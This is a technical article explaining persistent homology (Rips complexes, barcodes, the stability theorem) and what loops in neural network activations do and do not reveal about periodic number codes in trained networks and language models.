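# Persistent homology of neural activations and the significance of loops in number representations

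## Persistent homology and the idea of a periodic number code

Persistent homology is a method from computational topology for finding holes in a finite set of points. It works on any data with a meaningful distance between points, and it shows whether the points fall into separate clumps, form a ring or surround an empty space. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed it in the early 2000s. Neuroscientists adopted it to study recordings from animal brains, and researchers now apply it to the internal states of artificial neural networks, including their representations of numbers. If a network's states for 0, 1, 2 and so on lie around a ring, the network may encode numbers periodically, as a clock face encodes hours.

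### Activations as points

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which takes a vector, or list of numbers, and computes a new one. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the input is a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or numerals. The network looks up a learned vector for each token, called the token embedding, and keeps one running vector per token position. Each layer computes updates from these vectors and adds them back in. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. An activation is the network's vector at one layer and token position for one input.

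Each activation in the small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, is a point in 768-dimensional space. Giving the model the numerals 0 to 99 one at a time and recording its activation at the same layer produces a point cloud of 100 vectors. A model's embedding vectors also form a point cloud, and obtaining them doesn't require running the model on an input. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic and took one embedding vector per number. Their largest setting gave 197 points in 128 dimensions.

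Researchers usually examine such a cloud with principal component analysis, which projects the points onto the few directions along which they vary most. The blog post *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* argues for an alternative because nobody can inspect thousands of plots by eye and a flat plot may miss structure in the remaining directions. Persistent homology needs only the distances between the points, so it works in any number of dimensions.

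### Why numbers might lie on a circle

In some arithmetic tasks, the numbers wrap around. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, and three days after Saturday it is Tuesday. The last digit of 47 + 35 depends only on the 7 and the 5, and last digits return to 0 after 9. These tasks are all forms of addition modulo P, where the answer to a + b is the remainder when the sum is divided by P.

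A straight line is an awkward code for addition modulo P, because 11 and 0 are neighbours on a clock but would lie at opposite ends of the line. Placing the number n at the angle 2πn/P, at the point (cos 2πn/P, sin 2πn/P), turns addition into rotation. Nine o'clock is 270° and five hours are 150°; the sum, 420°, points the same way as 60°, which is two o'clock, so the wrap-around needs no separate rule. The network can compute the new position from products of the old coordinates, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and a similar formula holds for the sine. A pair of coordinates that vary as the cosine and sine of 2πn/T is a Fourier feature of period T, and a periodic number code is one that contains such a pair.

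Networks trained only on modular addition learn circular representations of numbers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies as evidence that the embedding of the number i is close to r(cos 2πi/P, sin 2πi/P), where P is the modulus, and that the network's output weights lie on a circle of their own. The theory of neural collapse, which describes how classifiers arrange their classes late in training, instead predicts that the P classes spread over P − 1 dimensions, all equally far from one another, so they would not form a ring.

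In language models, however, a concept that is cyclic in the world can lack a circle of the same period. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which hour comes four hours after 18:00. The model computed the sum on several planes at once, each with its own modulus, and some of the neurons involved had period 5 or 10, which suits decimal numerals better than hours.

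### From a long bar to a periodic code

Persistent homology represents each loop as a bar whose length is the range of scales over which the loop exists. The inference at issue goes from one bar being much longer than the rest to the activations forming a loop, and from that loop to the network having a periodic code. Tang and colleagues present the first step as general practice, in which long-lived features indicate meaningful structure and short-lived ones indicate noise. They describe the second step cautiously, saying their long bar is "consistent with" a periodic code. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, go further and call a jump in the length of the longest bar "mathematical proof" that a loop exists in the embedding space.

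Even if the activations form a loop, more evidence is needed to show that the loop is a periodic number code, because persistent homology doesn't use the points' labels. Randomly reassigning the numbers 0 to 96 to the same 97 vectors would leave every distance, and therefore every bar, unchanged. Zhang and colleagues evidently saw this, because they also measured whether the angle around the ring follows the number.

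Neuroscience offers a precedent for this kind of reasoning. *What can topology tell us about the neural code?* (Curto, 2016) describes place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular region of its surroundings. A theorem called the Nerve Lemma lets researchers recover the topology of a room from a record of which cells fire together, without knowing where any cell's region lies. A room with an obstacle in the middle gives a loop. Grid cells, whose firing fields repeat in a hexagonal pattern, give a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

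The theorem requires every region, and every overlap between regions, to be in one piece and free of holes. Curto draws a ring covered by regions, two of which overlap in two separate places, and the same calculation returns the topology of a single point. The loop in the room is visible in the firing only because place cells happen to respond in regions that meet this condition. Neuroscientists also do more than count loops. The software in *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of analysis, runs a shuffle control for each barcode, assigns every moment of brain activity an angle around the loop, and maps those angles back onto the animal's position.

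### From distances to bars

The calculation starts with a table of the distances between all pairs of points. We choose a scale r, join every two points that lie within distance r of each other, and fill in every triangle whose three sides are present. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex, or Rips complex, at scale r. The same rule extends to tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) uses a definition in which a set of points belongs to the complex when no two of them are more than r apart. Points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts are all called simplices. Edges and triangles are enough to study loops.

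Counting the loops in such a complex is a matter of linear algebra. *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* (2015) sets it out with the simplest arithmetic there is, in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. A collection of edges becomes a sum such as ab + bc + ac, and adding two collections cancels any edge that occurs in both. The boundary of an edge is the sum of its two endpoints; the boundary of a triangle is the sum of its three sides. A cycle is a sum of edges whose own boundary is zero, which means that the edges form one or more closed paths. Some cycles enclose nothing but filled triangles, and these are the boundaries. The first homology group, H1, is what remains of the cycles when two of them count as equal if they differ by a boundary:

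H1 = cycles / boundaries, and β1 = dim(cycles) − dim(boundaries).

The first Betti number, β1, is the number of independent loops. The *Roadmap* gives a small example with five points, a to e, the edges ab, ac, ad, bc and cd, and one filled triangle, abc. Its cycles are ab + bc + ac, ac + cd + ad, and the sum of these two, ab + bc + cd + ad. The first cycle is the boundary of the filled triangle, so it does not count as a loop. The other two differ by exactly that boundary, so they count as one loop. Subtracting the one independent boundary from the two independent cycles also gives β1 = 2 − 1 = 1.

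Each dimension has its own Betti number. β0 counts connected pieces (two in the example, since e stands alone) and β2 counts enclosed voids. A circle has Betti numbers (1,1,0), a torus (1,2,1) and a disc (1,0,0), and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses these signatures to tell the three shapes apart inside networks. Using 0/1 arithmetic doesn't change the Betti numbers of these shapes, though it does change those of some other surfaces, such as the Klein bottle.

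The loops found depend on r, and the data don't determine a single correct value. A very small r leaves the points isolated, while a very large one fills in every loop. Persistent homology therefore increases r from zero and tracks each loop as the complex grows. A loop's birth is the value of r at which it closes, its death is the value at which triangles fill it, and its bar is the interval between them. The barcode is the list of all bars. A persistence diagram shows the same information as points in a plane, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical axis, so loops that die soon after birth lie close to the diagonal.

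Researchers measure the length of a bar by its persistence, which is death minus birth, or by its persistence ratio, which is death divided by birth. Unlike persistence, the ratio does not change when all activations grow by a common factor, as they may from one layer to the next. Some programs also record the radius of a ball around each point instead of the distance between points, which halves every persistence but does not change the ratio.

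### Reducing the boundary matrix

A computer finds all the bars in a single pass. It lists the simplices in the order in which they enter as r grows, with each simplex after its faces, and builds the boundary matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if simplex i belongs to the boundary of simplex j and 0 otherwise. *Keeping it sparse* (2022) gives the standard reduction in four lines of pseudocode. The algorithm goes through the columns from left to right. As long as the lowest 1 of the current column is in the same row as the lowest 1 of some earlier column, it adds that earlier column to the current one, with 1 + 1 = 0. It moves to the next column when the current one is empty or no earlier column has its lowest 1 in the same row.

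*Computational and applied topology, tutorial* (2018) explains how to read the finished matrix. An empty column means that its simplex creates a new class, so an edge with an empty column closes a loop. If a triangle's column has its lowest 1 in the row of some edge, the triangle kills the loop that edge created. The scales at which the edge and the triangle appear are the ends of the bar.

Four points at the compass directions N, E, S and W of a circle of radius 1 show the whole procedure. Neighbours are √2 ≈ 1.414 apart and opposite points are 2 apart. The four points enter first, at scale 0, and the rest follows in this order:

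| Simplex | Scale | Boundary | Column after reduction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NE | 1.414 | N + E | N + E | joins two pieces |
| ES | 1.414 | E + S | E + S | joins two pieces |
| SW | 1.414 | S + W | S + W | joins two pieces |
| NW | 1.414 | N + W | empty | closes the square: birth of a loop |
| NS | 2 | N + S | empty | birth of a second loop |
| EW | 2 | E + W | empty | birth of a third loop |
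| NES | 2 | NE + ES + NS | NE + ES + NS | kills the loop of NS |
| NSW | 2 | SW + NW + NS | NE + ES + SW + NW | kills the loop of NW |
| NEW | 2 | NE + NW + EW | NE + NW + EW | kills the loop of EW |
| ESW | 2 | ES + SW + EW | empty | closes a void, which the solid tetrahedron fills at once |

The column of NW has its lowest 1 in row W, which SW already occupies, so the algorithm adds the column of SW and gets N + S. Row S belongs to ES, and adding that column gives N + E. Adding NE then gives zero, which means that the edge NW closes a loop. The triangle NSW later starts with its lowest 1 in row NS, the same row as NES. Adding the column of NES gives the sum of the square's four sides, with its lowest 1 in row NW. The algorithm therefore pairs NW with NSW, which gives a bar from 1.414 to 2. The loops created by NS and EW appear and are filled at scale 2, so their bars have length zero. These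 bars depend only on how the program breaks ties, and the program drops them.

The usual software is Ripser, by the mathematician Ulrich Bauer. It takes the points or their distances and returns the barcode. A naive program would soon run out of memory: *On the geometry and topology of representations* uses a cloud of 59² = 3,481 points, and the full Rips complex on that many points has about seven billion triangles. Ripser doesn't store the matrix but recomputes columns when it needs them. It also works with the transposed problem (cohomology), which is faster, and skips columns it knows will come out empty. It recognises many pairs from the simplices next to them, without any reduction. These shortcuts save time and memory without changing the bars.

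### What stability does and does not promise

Activations contain noise, but the stability theorem guarantees that small shifts of the points change the barcode only slightly. Suppose the points of two clouds can be paired so that each distance in one cloud differs by at most δ from the corresponding distance in the other. Then their bars can also be paired so that births and deaths differ by at most δ, and only bars of length 2δ or less can be left unpaired. This holds because every edge and triangle present in one cloud at scale r is present in the other by scale r + δ.

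The general form compares two standard measures. The bottleneck distance between two diagrams is, in the definition that *Sliding Window Persistence of Quasiperiodic Functions* (2021) gives, the smallest δ for which such a matching of bars exists. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance between two clouds is half the largest discrepancy in distances under the best way of matching their points. For Rips complexes, as *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) states it,

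bottleneck distance ≤ 2 × Gromov–Hausdorff distance.

*Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (2012) proves the theorem and notes that the bound is tight. Ten evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have a bar from 0.618 to 1.902, as explained below. If noise changes no distance by more than 0.2, the theorem guarantees a bar that starts by 0.818 and lasts until at least 1.702, so the ratio of its end to its start is at least 2.08.

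The guarantee requires that every distance change little, so it fails if even one stray point is added. An eleventh point at the centre of the circle joins to all the others at scale 1. The triangles around it then fill the ring, and the bar ends at 1 instead of 1.902.

High dimension is a worse problem. If each of 768 coordinates carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a twentieth of the circle's radius, every point moves by about 0.05 × √768 ≈ 1.4. That is more than the radius itself, so the bound is no longer useful. In practice, all squared distances grow by about 2 × 768 × 0.05² = 3.84. The bar that ran from 0.618 to 1.902 now runs from roughly 2.05 to 2.73, and the ratio drops from 3.08 to about 1.3. The barcode hardly shows the ring, even though it still exists in two of the dimensions.

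The theorem also can't establish whether a bar is surprising, because it only compares one cloud with another, and a random cloud has a stable barcode too.

### Evenly spaced points on a circle

A perfect circular code is a useful baseline. It consists of n equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with n at least 4. Two points k steps apart are at distance 2 sin(πk/n). The loop is born when the distance threshold reaches 2 sin(π/n), because all neighbouring points then connect and close the polygon.

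Its death follows from a counting argument. At a scale that allows edges of up to k steps, a walk around the three sides of a triangle covers at most 3k steps. If 3k is less than n, the walk cannot get around the circle and can only go out and come back, and no combination of such triangles fills the hole in the middle. As soon as 3k reaches n there is a triangle whose sides go once around, and with it the loop dies. The smallest such k is n/3 rounded up to a whole number, written ⌈n/3⌉. Hence

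birth = 2 sin(π/n), death = 2 sin(π⌈n/3⌉/n).

Adamaszek and Adams (2015) give the full theory in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*. They measure distances along the arc of a circle of circumference 1, which the formulas here convert to straight-line distances. They show that the complex has the topology of a circle exactly while k/n lies between 0 and 1/3. As k/n increases further, the complex takes on the topology of spheres of dimension 3, 5 and upwards before it fills in completely, even though the data still lie on a flat circle. When n is a multiple of three, the complex also has n/3 − 1 voids at k = n/3. Twelve evenly spaced points therefore produce three voids between the scales 1.732 and 1.932, so checking for the Betti numbers (1,1,0) at a single scale can miss the circle.

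| Points n | For instance | Birth | Death | Persistence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | compass directions | 1.414 | 2.000 | 0.586 | 1.41 |
| 7 | weekdays | 0.868 | 1.950 | 1.082 | 2.25 |
| 10 | last digits | 0.618 | 1.902 | 1.284 | 3.08 |
| 12 | months | 0.518 | 1.732 | 1.214 | 3.35 |
| 24 | hours | 0.261 | 1.732 | 1.471 | 6.63 |
| 100 | numbers 0 to 99 | 0.063 | 1.753 | 1.690 | 27.9 |

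Every row describes a perfect circle, but the ratios differ by a factor of almost twenty. Death settles near √3 ≈ 1.732, while birth shrinks with the gaps between neighbours, so the ratio is about 0.28 n for large n. The ratio therefore measures how densely the points cover the circle at least as much as how circular they are. Persistence varies less, but it is lower for twelve points than for ten because of the rounding in ⌈n/3⌉.

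Uneven spacing makes matters worse, since the loop closes only when the largest gap does. For n random points, the largest gap averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n of the circumference. For twenty points that is 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for even spacing. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* illustrates the method with twenty points from a circle, whose bar runs from 0.85 to 1.79. The ratio of those endpoints is 2.1, whereas twenty evenly spaced points would give 5.7, and even seven would give more than 2.1. At some scales a random sample from a circle may not have the topology of a circle, and *Homotopy distributions for Vietoris-Rips complexes of random circle samples* (2026) calculates the exact probability of each possible shape.

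With only a few labels, the ratio of a loop's death to its birth has a strict upper limit. For n points on a circle of radius 1, the birth is at least 2 sin(π/n) and the death is at most 2, so the ratio is at most 1/sin(π/n), which is 2.30 for the seven weekdays. Recording each weekday in a thousand different sentences barely raises this limit if the points still form seven clusters with gaps between them. A cut-off of 3 would therefore reject any circular arrangement of the weekdays and accept the ten digits only if their spacing were almost perfectly even. Researchers should compare an observed bar with those from random clouds with the same number of points before calling it long.

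## What loops a periodic number code should produce

Comparing an observed bar with those from random point clouds is useful only if we know which bars a periodic code would produce. The simplest case is a regular polygon, but networks often combine several periods or add a part that grows with the number, which makes their barcodes look quite different. Uncited values below are our own calculations for idealised codes, not measurements from networks.

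These codes are easy to calculate with because the distance between two numbers depends only on their difference. If a code contains Fourier features with periods T₁, T₂ and so on, and A₁, A₂ and so on are their amplitudes (the radii of the circles), the squared distance between n and n + d is

4A₁² sin²(πd/T₁) + 4A₂² sin²(πd/T₂) + …

A part that rises by c with each number adds c²d² to the squared distance between numbers that differ by d. Because the distance depends only on d, we can sort the differences by distance, add all edges with the same difference at once, and see which loops close and which triangles fill them.

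### One period

In arithmetic modulo p, a network can place the number n at the angle 2πkn/p for any whole number k from 1 to p − 1. The frequency k is the number of times we go around the circle while counting from 0 to p. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports circles with k = 17, 3 and 44 in the embedding of one small network trained on addition modulo 59.

On the circle with k = 17, the numbers 0 and 1 are 17 places apart. The number next to 0 is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 59, so the order around the circle is 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on. This makes 7 the inverse of 17 modulo 59, and in general neighbours on the circle differ by the inverse of k. For k = 3 they differ by 20, and for k = 44 by 4, with the numbers running in the opposite direction.

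All 58 frequencies use the same 59 positions, so they all have the same barcode, a single H1 bar from 0.106 to 1.75 with a persistence ratio of 16.4. The barcode therefore can't be used to identify the frequency k. Unless k is 1 or 58, a perfect circular code would fail a check that 1 lies next to 0 and 2 next to 1.

Since 59 is prime, every k has an inverse. With other moduli, k and the modulus can share a factor, and then some numbers have the same position. Modulo 12 with k = 2, numbers six apart share a position, which leaves a hexagon with an H1 bar from 1 to 1.73. Only three positions remain with k = 4 and two with k = 6, too few for a loop. A feature of period 2 or 3 therefore never produces an H1 bar by itself, however strong it is.

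The cosine and sine parts may also have unequal amplitudes a and b, which turns the circle into an ellipse. Perea (2018), in *Topological Time Series Analysis*, gives the scale at which the bar of a densely sampled ellipse ends, provided that the longer semi-axis a is less than √2 times b:

death = 4√3ab² / (a² + 3b²).

This is √3 when a = b = 1, as for the circle, but only 1.45 when a = 1 and b = 0.75. When Perea wrote, mathematicians had no exact formula for flatter ellipses.

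### The helix

A helix adds a steady rise to the circle. The curve is contractible, meaning we can shrink it to a point along its own length, so it has no loop. The Rips complex of points on a helix can still contain a loop, because it also joins points on neighbouring turns.

Suppose the integers 0 to 99 lie on a helix of radius 1, with ten integers per turn and a rise of c = 0.1 per integer, so that numbers with the same last digit lie directly above one another. Consecutive integers join at scale 0.63 and form a chain. At scale 1.00, integers ten apart also join, and each of these 90 new edges closes a loop. At 1.09, integers nine apart join, and the resulting triangles fill the gaps between turns, which ends 89 of the loops. This leaves something like the wall of a cylinder, with one loop around it. That loop lasts until 1.94, when integers four apart join and triangles such as 0, 3,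 7 encircle the axis.

The barcode thus has one long bar, from 1.00 to 1.94, and 89 short ones, from 1.00 to 1.09. The long bar depends strongly on how steep the helix is:

| Rise per integer c | Birth | Death | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.90 | 3.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 1.91 | 3.08 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 0.15 | 1.48 | 1.99 | 1.34 |
| 0.20 | 1.90 | 2.06 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | – | – | no bar |

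The bar vanishes at c = 1/√17 (about 0.24). Above this value, integers eight apart are closer than integers nine or ten apart, so the first edges between turns join integers eight apart. Each of these edges immediately completes a filled triangle with the integer halfway between its ends, and no loop can form. The period of 10 is as exact at c = 0.25 as at c = 0.05, but the barcode no longer shows it.

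The loop can persist even when the linear rise accounts for most of the variance. At c = 0.1 the rise accounts for 89 per cent of the variance of these 100 points, and at the point where the bar vanishes, 98 per cent. Removing the direction of the rise before computing the distances would restore the full circle.

### Several periods at once

Most of the theory for mixed periods comes from the study of signals. In *Sliding Windows and Persistence*, Perea and Harer (2013) slide a short window along a signal and turn each window into a point whose coordinates are equally spaced values of the signal. They prove that, for a periodic signal made of finitely many waves and a suitable window length, the centred and rescaled points have the form of a number code with several periods. Each wave contributes a circle whose radius is proportional to the wave's strength. The points lie on a closed curve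 that winds around a torus with one dimension per wave. During one pass along the curve, the component with a third of the full period goes around its circle three times.

A closed curve has a loop, and Perea and Harer show that it lasts at least until the distance scale reaches √3 times the radius of the largest circle. Their proof projects all points onto the plane of that circle. Projection never lengthens a distance, so triangles that fill the loop in the full space would also fill its image in the plane. On a circle, this can't happen at a scale below √3 times the radius.

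The guarantee requires the points to follow the curve closely enough for the loop to close before that scale. The calculation must also use rational numbers or arithmetic modulo a prime larger than the number of turns of the fastest wave, because the image of the loop may go around the circle several times, and two turns count as zero in arithmetic modulo 2.

Perea and Harer illustrate how the arithmetic used to compute homology affects the result. Their signal combines a wave of period T and strength 0.6 with another of period T/2 and strength 0.8. Points half a period apart on the signal's curve agree in the faster part and are opposite in the slower one, so they are 1.2 apart. The straight segments between such pairs form a Möbius strip whose edge is the curve. In arithmetic modulo 2, the boundaries of the strip's triangles add up to exactly this edge, which ends the loop at a scale of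 about 1.2. In arithmetic modulo 3, the same loop lasts until at least 0.8 × √3 ≈ 1.39. Periods 10 and 5, which are common in language models, have the same two-to-one ratio.

#### Ten digits with periods 10, 5 and 2

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2 in the number embeddings of every pretrained language model they examined, and in older word embeddings as well. All three periods divide 10. In a code that contains nothing else, a number's position depends only on its last digit, so ten points represent all the integers. Period 2 needs just one coordinate, which is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. The squared distances are as follows:

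| Difference between digits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From period 10 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 2.62 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
| From period 5 | 1.38 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 1.38 | 0 |
| From period 2 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Sum, equal amplitudes | 5.76 | 5.00 | 10.24 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| Sum, periods 5 and 2 at half amplitude | 1.73 | 2.29 | 4.52 | 3.96 | 5.00 |

Suppose first that all three amplitudes are 1. The shortest distance is √5 ≈ 2.24, between digits that differ by 2 or by 4. At that scale the five even digits all join one another and form a filled simplex, and the five odd digits form another. Consecutive digits join at 2.40, which adds ten edges between the two simplices. These edges would create nine loops, but each run of three consecutive digits, such as 0, 1, 2, becomes a filled triangle at the same scale, so no loop remains. The complex then has Betti numbers (1,0,1), those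 of a hollow sphere, and no loop appears at any larger scale.

This code has no H1 bar even though it separates all ten digits and all its parts are periodic, so a periodic code need not produce a loop.

This happens because the circles place the same pairs of digits at different distances. Digits that are close in the period-10 part are far apart in the period-2 part. Digits 4 apart are almost opposite each other in the period-10 part but close in the period-5 part. Period 10 alone produces a bar with a ratio of 3.08. Adding period 5 at equal strength lowers the ratio to 1.68, and adding period 2 removes the bar.

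Halving the amplitudes of periods 5 and 2 restores the loop. Consecutive digits now join first, at 1.31, and close a ring. Digits two apart join at 1.51 without filling the ring, and digits four apart fill it at 1.99. The ratio is about 1.5, half that of the pure circle. The loop disappears only when the amplitudes are exactly equal, but the ratio is just 1.05 when periods 5 and 2 have 0.9 times the amplitude of period 10.

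None of this contradicts Perea and Harer's guarantee. At equal amplitudes, their condition on point spacing would require at least 29 evenly spaced points per period of 10, but there are only ten digits. A continuous curve with the same three periods would have a loop, but its ten samples are too far apart to show it.

#### Three frequencies modulo 59

Modular addition raises the same problem, because networks trained on it usually learn several frequencies. Zhong and colleagues tested a network with circles at k = 17, 3 and 44. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent when they kept only one circle and 91.4 per cent with all three. Each circle alone has a bar with a ratio of 16.4. One might expect the three together to give either one such bar or three.

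They give two short bars if all the circles have radius 1. The closest numbers now differ by 20 (distance 1.46), by 4 (1.51) and by 24 (1.52). Since 20 + 4 = 24, these edges form triangles, and six triangles meet at every number, as in a flat triangular tiling. With only 59 numbers, the tiling has to close up on itself, and it forms a torus. The number of points minus edges plus triangles is 59 − 177 + 118 = 0, as it should be for a torus.

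A torus has two independent loops. In 0/1 arithmetic, their bars run from 1.46 to 2.12 and from 1.51 to 2.25, with death-to-birth ratios of 1.45 and 1.49. The number of long bars therefore doesn't equal the number of frequencies. Adding frequencies shortens the bars, even though it makes the code more useful to the network.

Tang and colleagues' trained embeddings also concentrate on a few frequencies, and their persistence diagrams show one dominant loop and several weaker ones. A single regular polygon has exactly one H1 bar, so the weaker bars must come from something else, such as further frequencies or noise.

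### Lines and open curves

Points on a straight line never produce a loop. At any scale r, the neighbours of the rightmost point all lie within r to its left, so they are within r of each other. The rightmost point and its neighbours therefore form one filled simplex, so removing the point doesn't change the number of loops. Repeating this leaves a single point, which has no loop.

A number code can have a strong Fourier peak even if all its points lie on a line. Fu and colleagues construct such a code by writing each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder on division by T, and placing it at Ar + Bm. If B is small compared with A, the position rises with r and falls back nearly to the start every T numbers. The Fourier spectrum has a peak at period T whatever the size of B. But as B grows, numbers with different remainders become mixed up, until no linear classifier can recover the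 remainder much better than chance. Fu and colleagues use this construction to prove that a Fourier peak is necessary but not sufficient for reading off the remainder. A Fourier peak also doesn't imply a loop, since the points stay on a line for every A and B.

A similar failure occurs when a cosine lacks its matching sine. If θ = 2πn/p, the coordinates cos θ and cos 2θ are both periodic in n. However, cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so all the points lie on a piece of a parabola. The numbers n and p − n map to the same point, and there is no loop. A Fourier feature therefore has to include both the cosine and the sine of the same angle.

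Zhong and colleagues found non-circular embeddings in trained networks. Some were close to a line, and others resembled Lissajous figures, the curves that arise when each coordinate oscillates at its own frequency. They measured circularity by taking the first four principal components of an embedding and averaging the share of each that a single frequency explains. With a threshold of 99.5 per cent, 34.31 per cent of their one-layer transformers were circular, compared with 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 per cent of those with two, three and four layers. A perfect score doesn't guarantee a circle, because the measure checks each component separately and doesn't test whether cosines and sines come in pairs.

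An open curve can also mislead by producing a loop when nothing in the code repeats. Suppose a network encodes only the size of a number, and its activations for 0 to 100 lie along a 300° arc of a circle of radius 1. The ends, 0 and 100, are then at distance 1 from each other. If the points are closely spaced, a loop closes at scale 1 and lasts until about 1.73. The ratio of these two scales, 1.73, is higher than that of the ten digits with periods 5 and 2 at half amplitude. A half-circle produces no loop, but any arc of more than 240° does, because the gap between its ends is shorter than √3, the scale at which triangles fill the circle.

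Several strong periods, a steep rise or a missing sine can keep a period from showing up in the barcode. A bar can also appear without any period if the number line curves back towards its own start.

### Pairs of numbers

In addition tasks, researchers often record one activation for each pair (a, b) instead of one for each number. If the network keeps the two numbers on separate circles, the points form a torus, with one loop for changing a and another for changing b. *Künneth Formulae in Persistent Homology* (2019) shows how to derive the bars of such a product from the bars of its factors. The rule applies when the distance between two pairs is the larger of the distances in the two factors, and for this torus it gives two copies of the circle's bar.

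Straight-line distance gives the same two long bars, by Perea and Harer's projection argument. For all 59² = 3,481 pairs modulo 59, the long bars run from 0.106 to 1.75. Another 3,480 short bars run from 0.106 to 0.151. Each short bar comes from a small square of four pairs, such as (a, b), (a + 1, b), (a + 1, b + 1) and (a, b + 1) when k = 1, whose diagonal is longer than its sides.

A single number can also trace out a torus if its code has two periods with no common multiple. Perea shows this with the signal cos t + cos √3t, which never repeats exactly. Its sliding-window points gradually cover a torus, and the barcode has two long H1 bars and one long bar for the enclosed void. *Sliding Window Persistence of Quasiperiodic Functions* extends this to any number of independent frequencies, each of which adds a dimension to the torus. Two long H1 bars could therefore come from a pair of numbers,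 each on its own circle, from one number with two unrelated periods, or from the three equally strong frequencies modulo 59.

The next step of the computation need not preserve the torus. In the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call Pizza, the network averages the embeddings of a and b. These averages fill the inside of the circle and form a disc, which has no loop.

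## Turning activations into a point cloud

The codes in the previous section contained only a number, but a real activation also holds information about the preceding words, the prompt's format, how common the numeral is, and much else. All of this affects the distances between activations, and therefore the barcode. Researchers have to decide which vectors to record and how to measure distance. Uncited figures are again our own calculations for idealised codes.

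### Why high-dimensional distances hide a loop

A network normally computes the same activation whenever it gets the same input, so "noise" here means everything that varies from point to point without following the code. The earlier example with 768 coordinates showed how such noise can hide a ring. In general, independent noise of standard deviation σ in d coordinates adds about 2dσ² to every squared distance, because the difference between two points has a noise variance of 2σ² per coordinate. For the same ten points on a circle of radius 1 and σ = 0.05, the average distances give these bars:

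| Dimensions d | Added to squared distances | Birth | Death | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0 | 0.62 | 1.90 | 3.08 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.93 | 2.78 |
| 128 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 768 | 3.84 | 2.05 | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| 4,096 | 20.48 | 4.57 | 4.91 | 1.07 |

At 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the bar almost disappears. If we could find 20 dimensions that contain the circle, the ratio would rise back to about 2.8. Individual distances also vary around these averages, which tends to shorten the bar further.

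Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, show that persistent homology fails differently in low and high dimensions. When the data are a noisy circle in the plane, some points land in the middle, so triangles fill the loop early. In 50 dimensions hardly any points land there, but all distances become similar and the loop's bar can't be told apart from the short ones. Methods that protect against outliers therefore don't solve the high-dimensional problem. For example, distance-to-measure handled outliers in the plane perfectly, but in 50 dimensions it failed at lower noise levels than ordinary distance did.

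In *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, the source of the stability bound quoted earlier, Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) prove what happens as d grows while the number of points stays fixed. If the noise has variance ν per coordinate, every distance approaches √(2νd), and the points approach the corners of a regular simplex. All edges of a regular simplex enter the Rips complex at once, so the complex never has a loop. The H1 bars of the noisy cloud keep a bounded length while their births grow without limit, so the persistence ratio tends to 1. The bottleneck distance to the true barcode also stays bounded, but this doesn't guarantee that the true loop survives, because the matching may leave it unpaired.

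### Which activation to record

Embedding vectors are the simplest choice of points because they don't depend on the prompt. They suit small networks trained on modular addition, where every number is a token. In a language model, a numeral may consist of several tokens, and later layers can build a periodic code that the embeddings lack. The residual stream shows such codes, but researchers who use it have to choose a layer and a token position.

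The token position determines which number an activation can represent. Most language models process text from left to right, so in "a + b =" the activation at a can't depend on b. The activation at the equals sign may encode a, b or their sum. Varying b across prompts separates a circle for a from a circle for a + b, which look identical when b is fixed because the sum is then a shifted copy of a.

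*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses the final token at five evenly spaced layers, a choice that doesn't depend on the barcodes. Searching 32 layers and five token positions for the longest bar would produce 160 barcodes, and the longest bar among them may well be long by chance. A long bar at one layer that is absent from the layers before and after is a warning sign that it arose by chance. Each layer adds an update to the existing vector, so we'd usually expect a strong code to persist for a few layers.

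### One point per number or one per prompt

Recording each number's activations in a single prompt gives the smallest cloud and leaves all the noise in it. Averaging them over m prompts divides the noise variance by m. With 100 prompts, the ratio for the ten points in 4,096 dimensions rises from 1.07 to 2.55. Averaging removes only what differs between prompts, so the effects of anything specific to a numeral, such as its frequency in ordinary text, remain.

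Averaging over prompts can also destroy a loop. If the numbers lie on the same circle in two equal groups of prompts, but each number is half a turn further round in one group than in the other, then every number's average is at the centre of the circle and the loop disappears.

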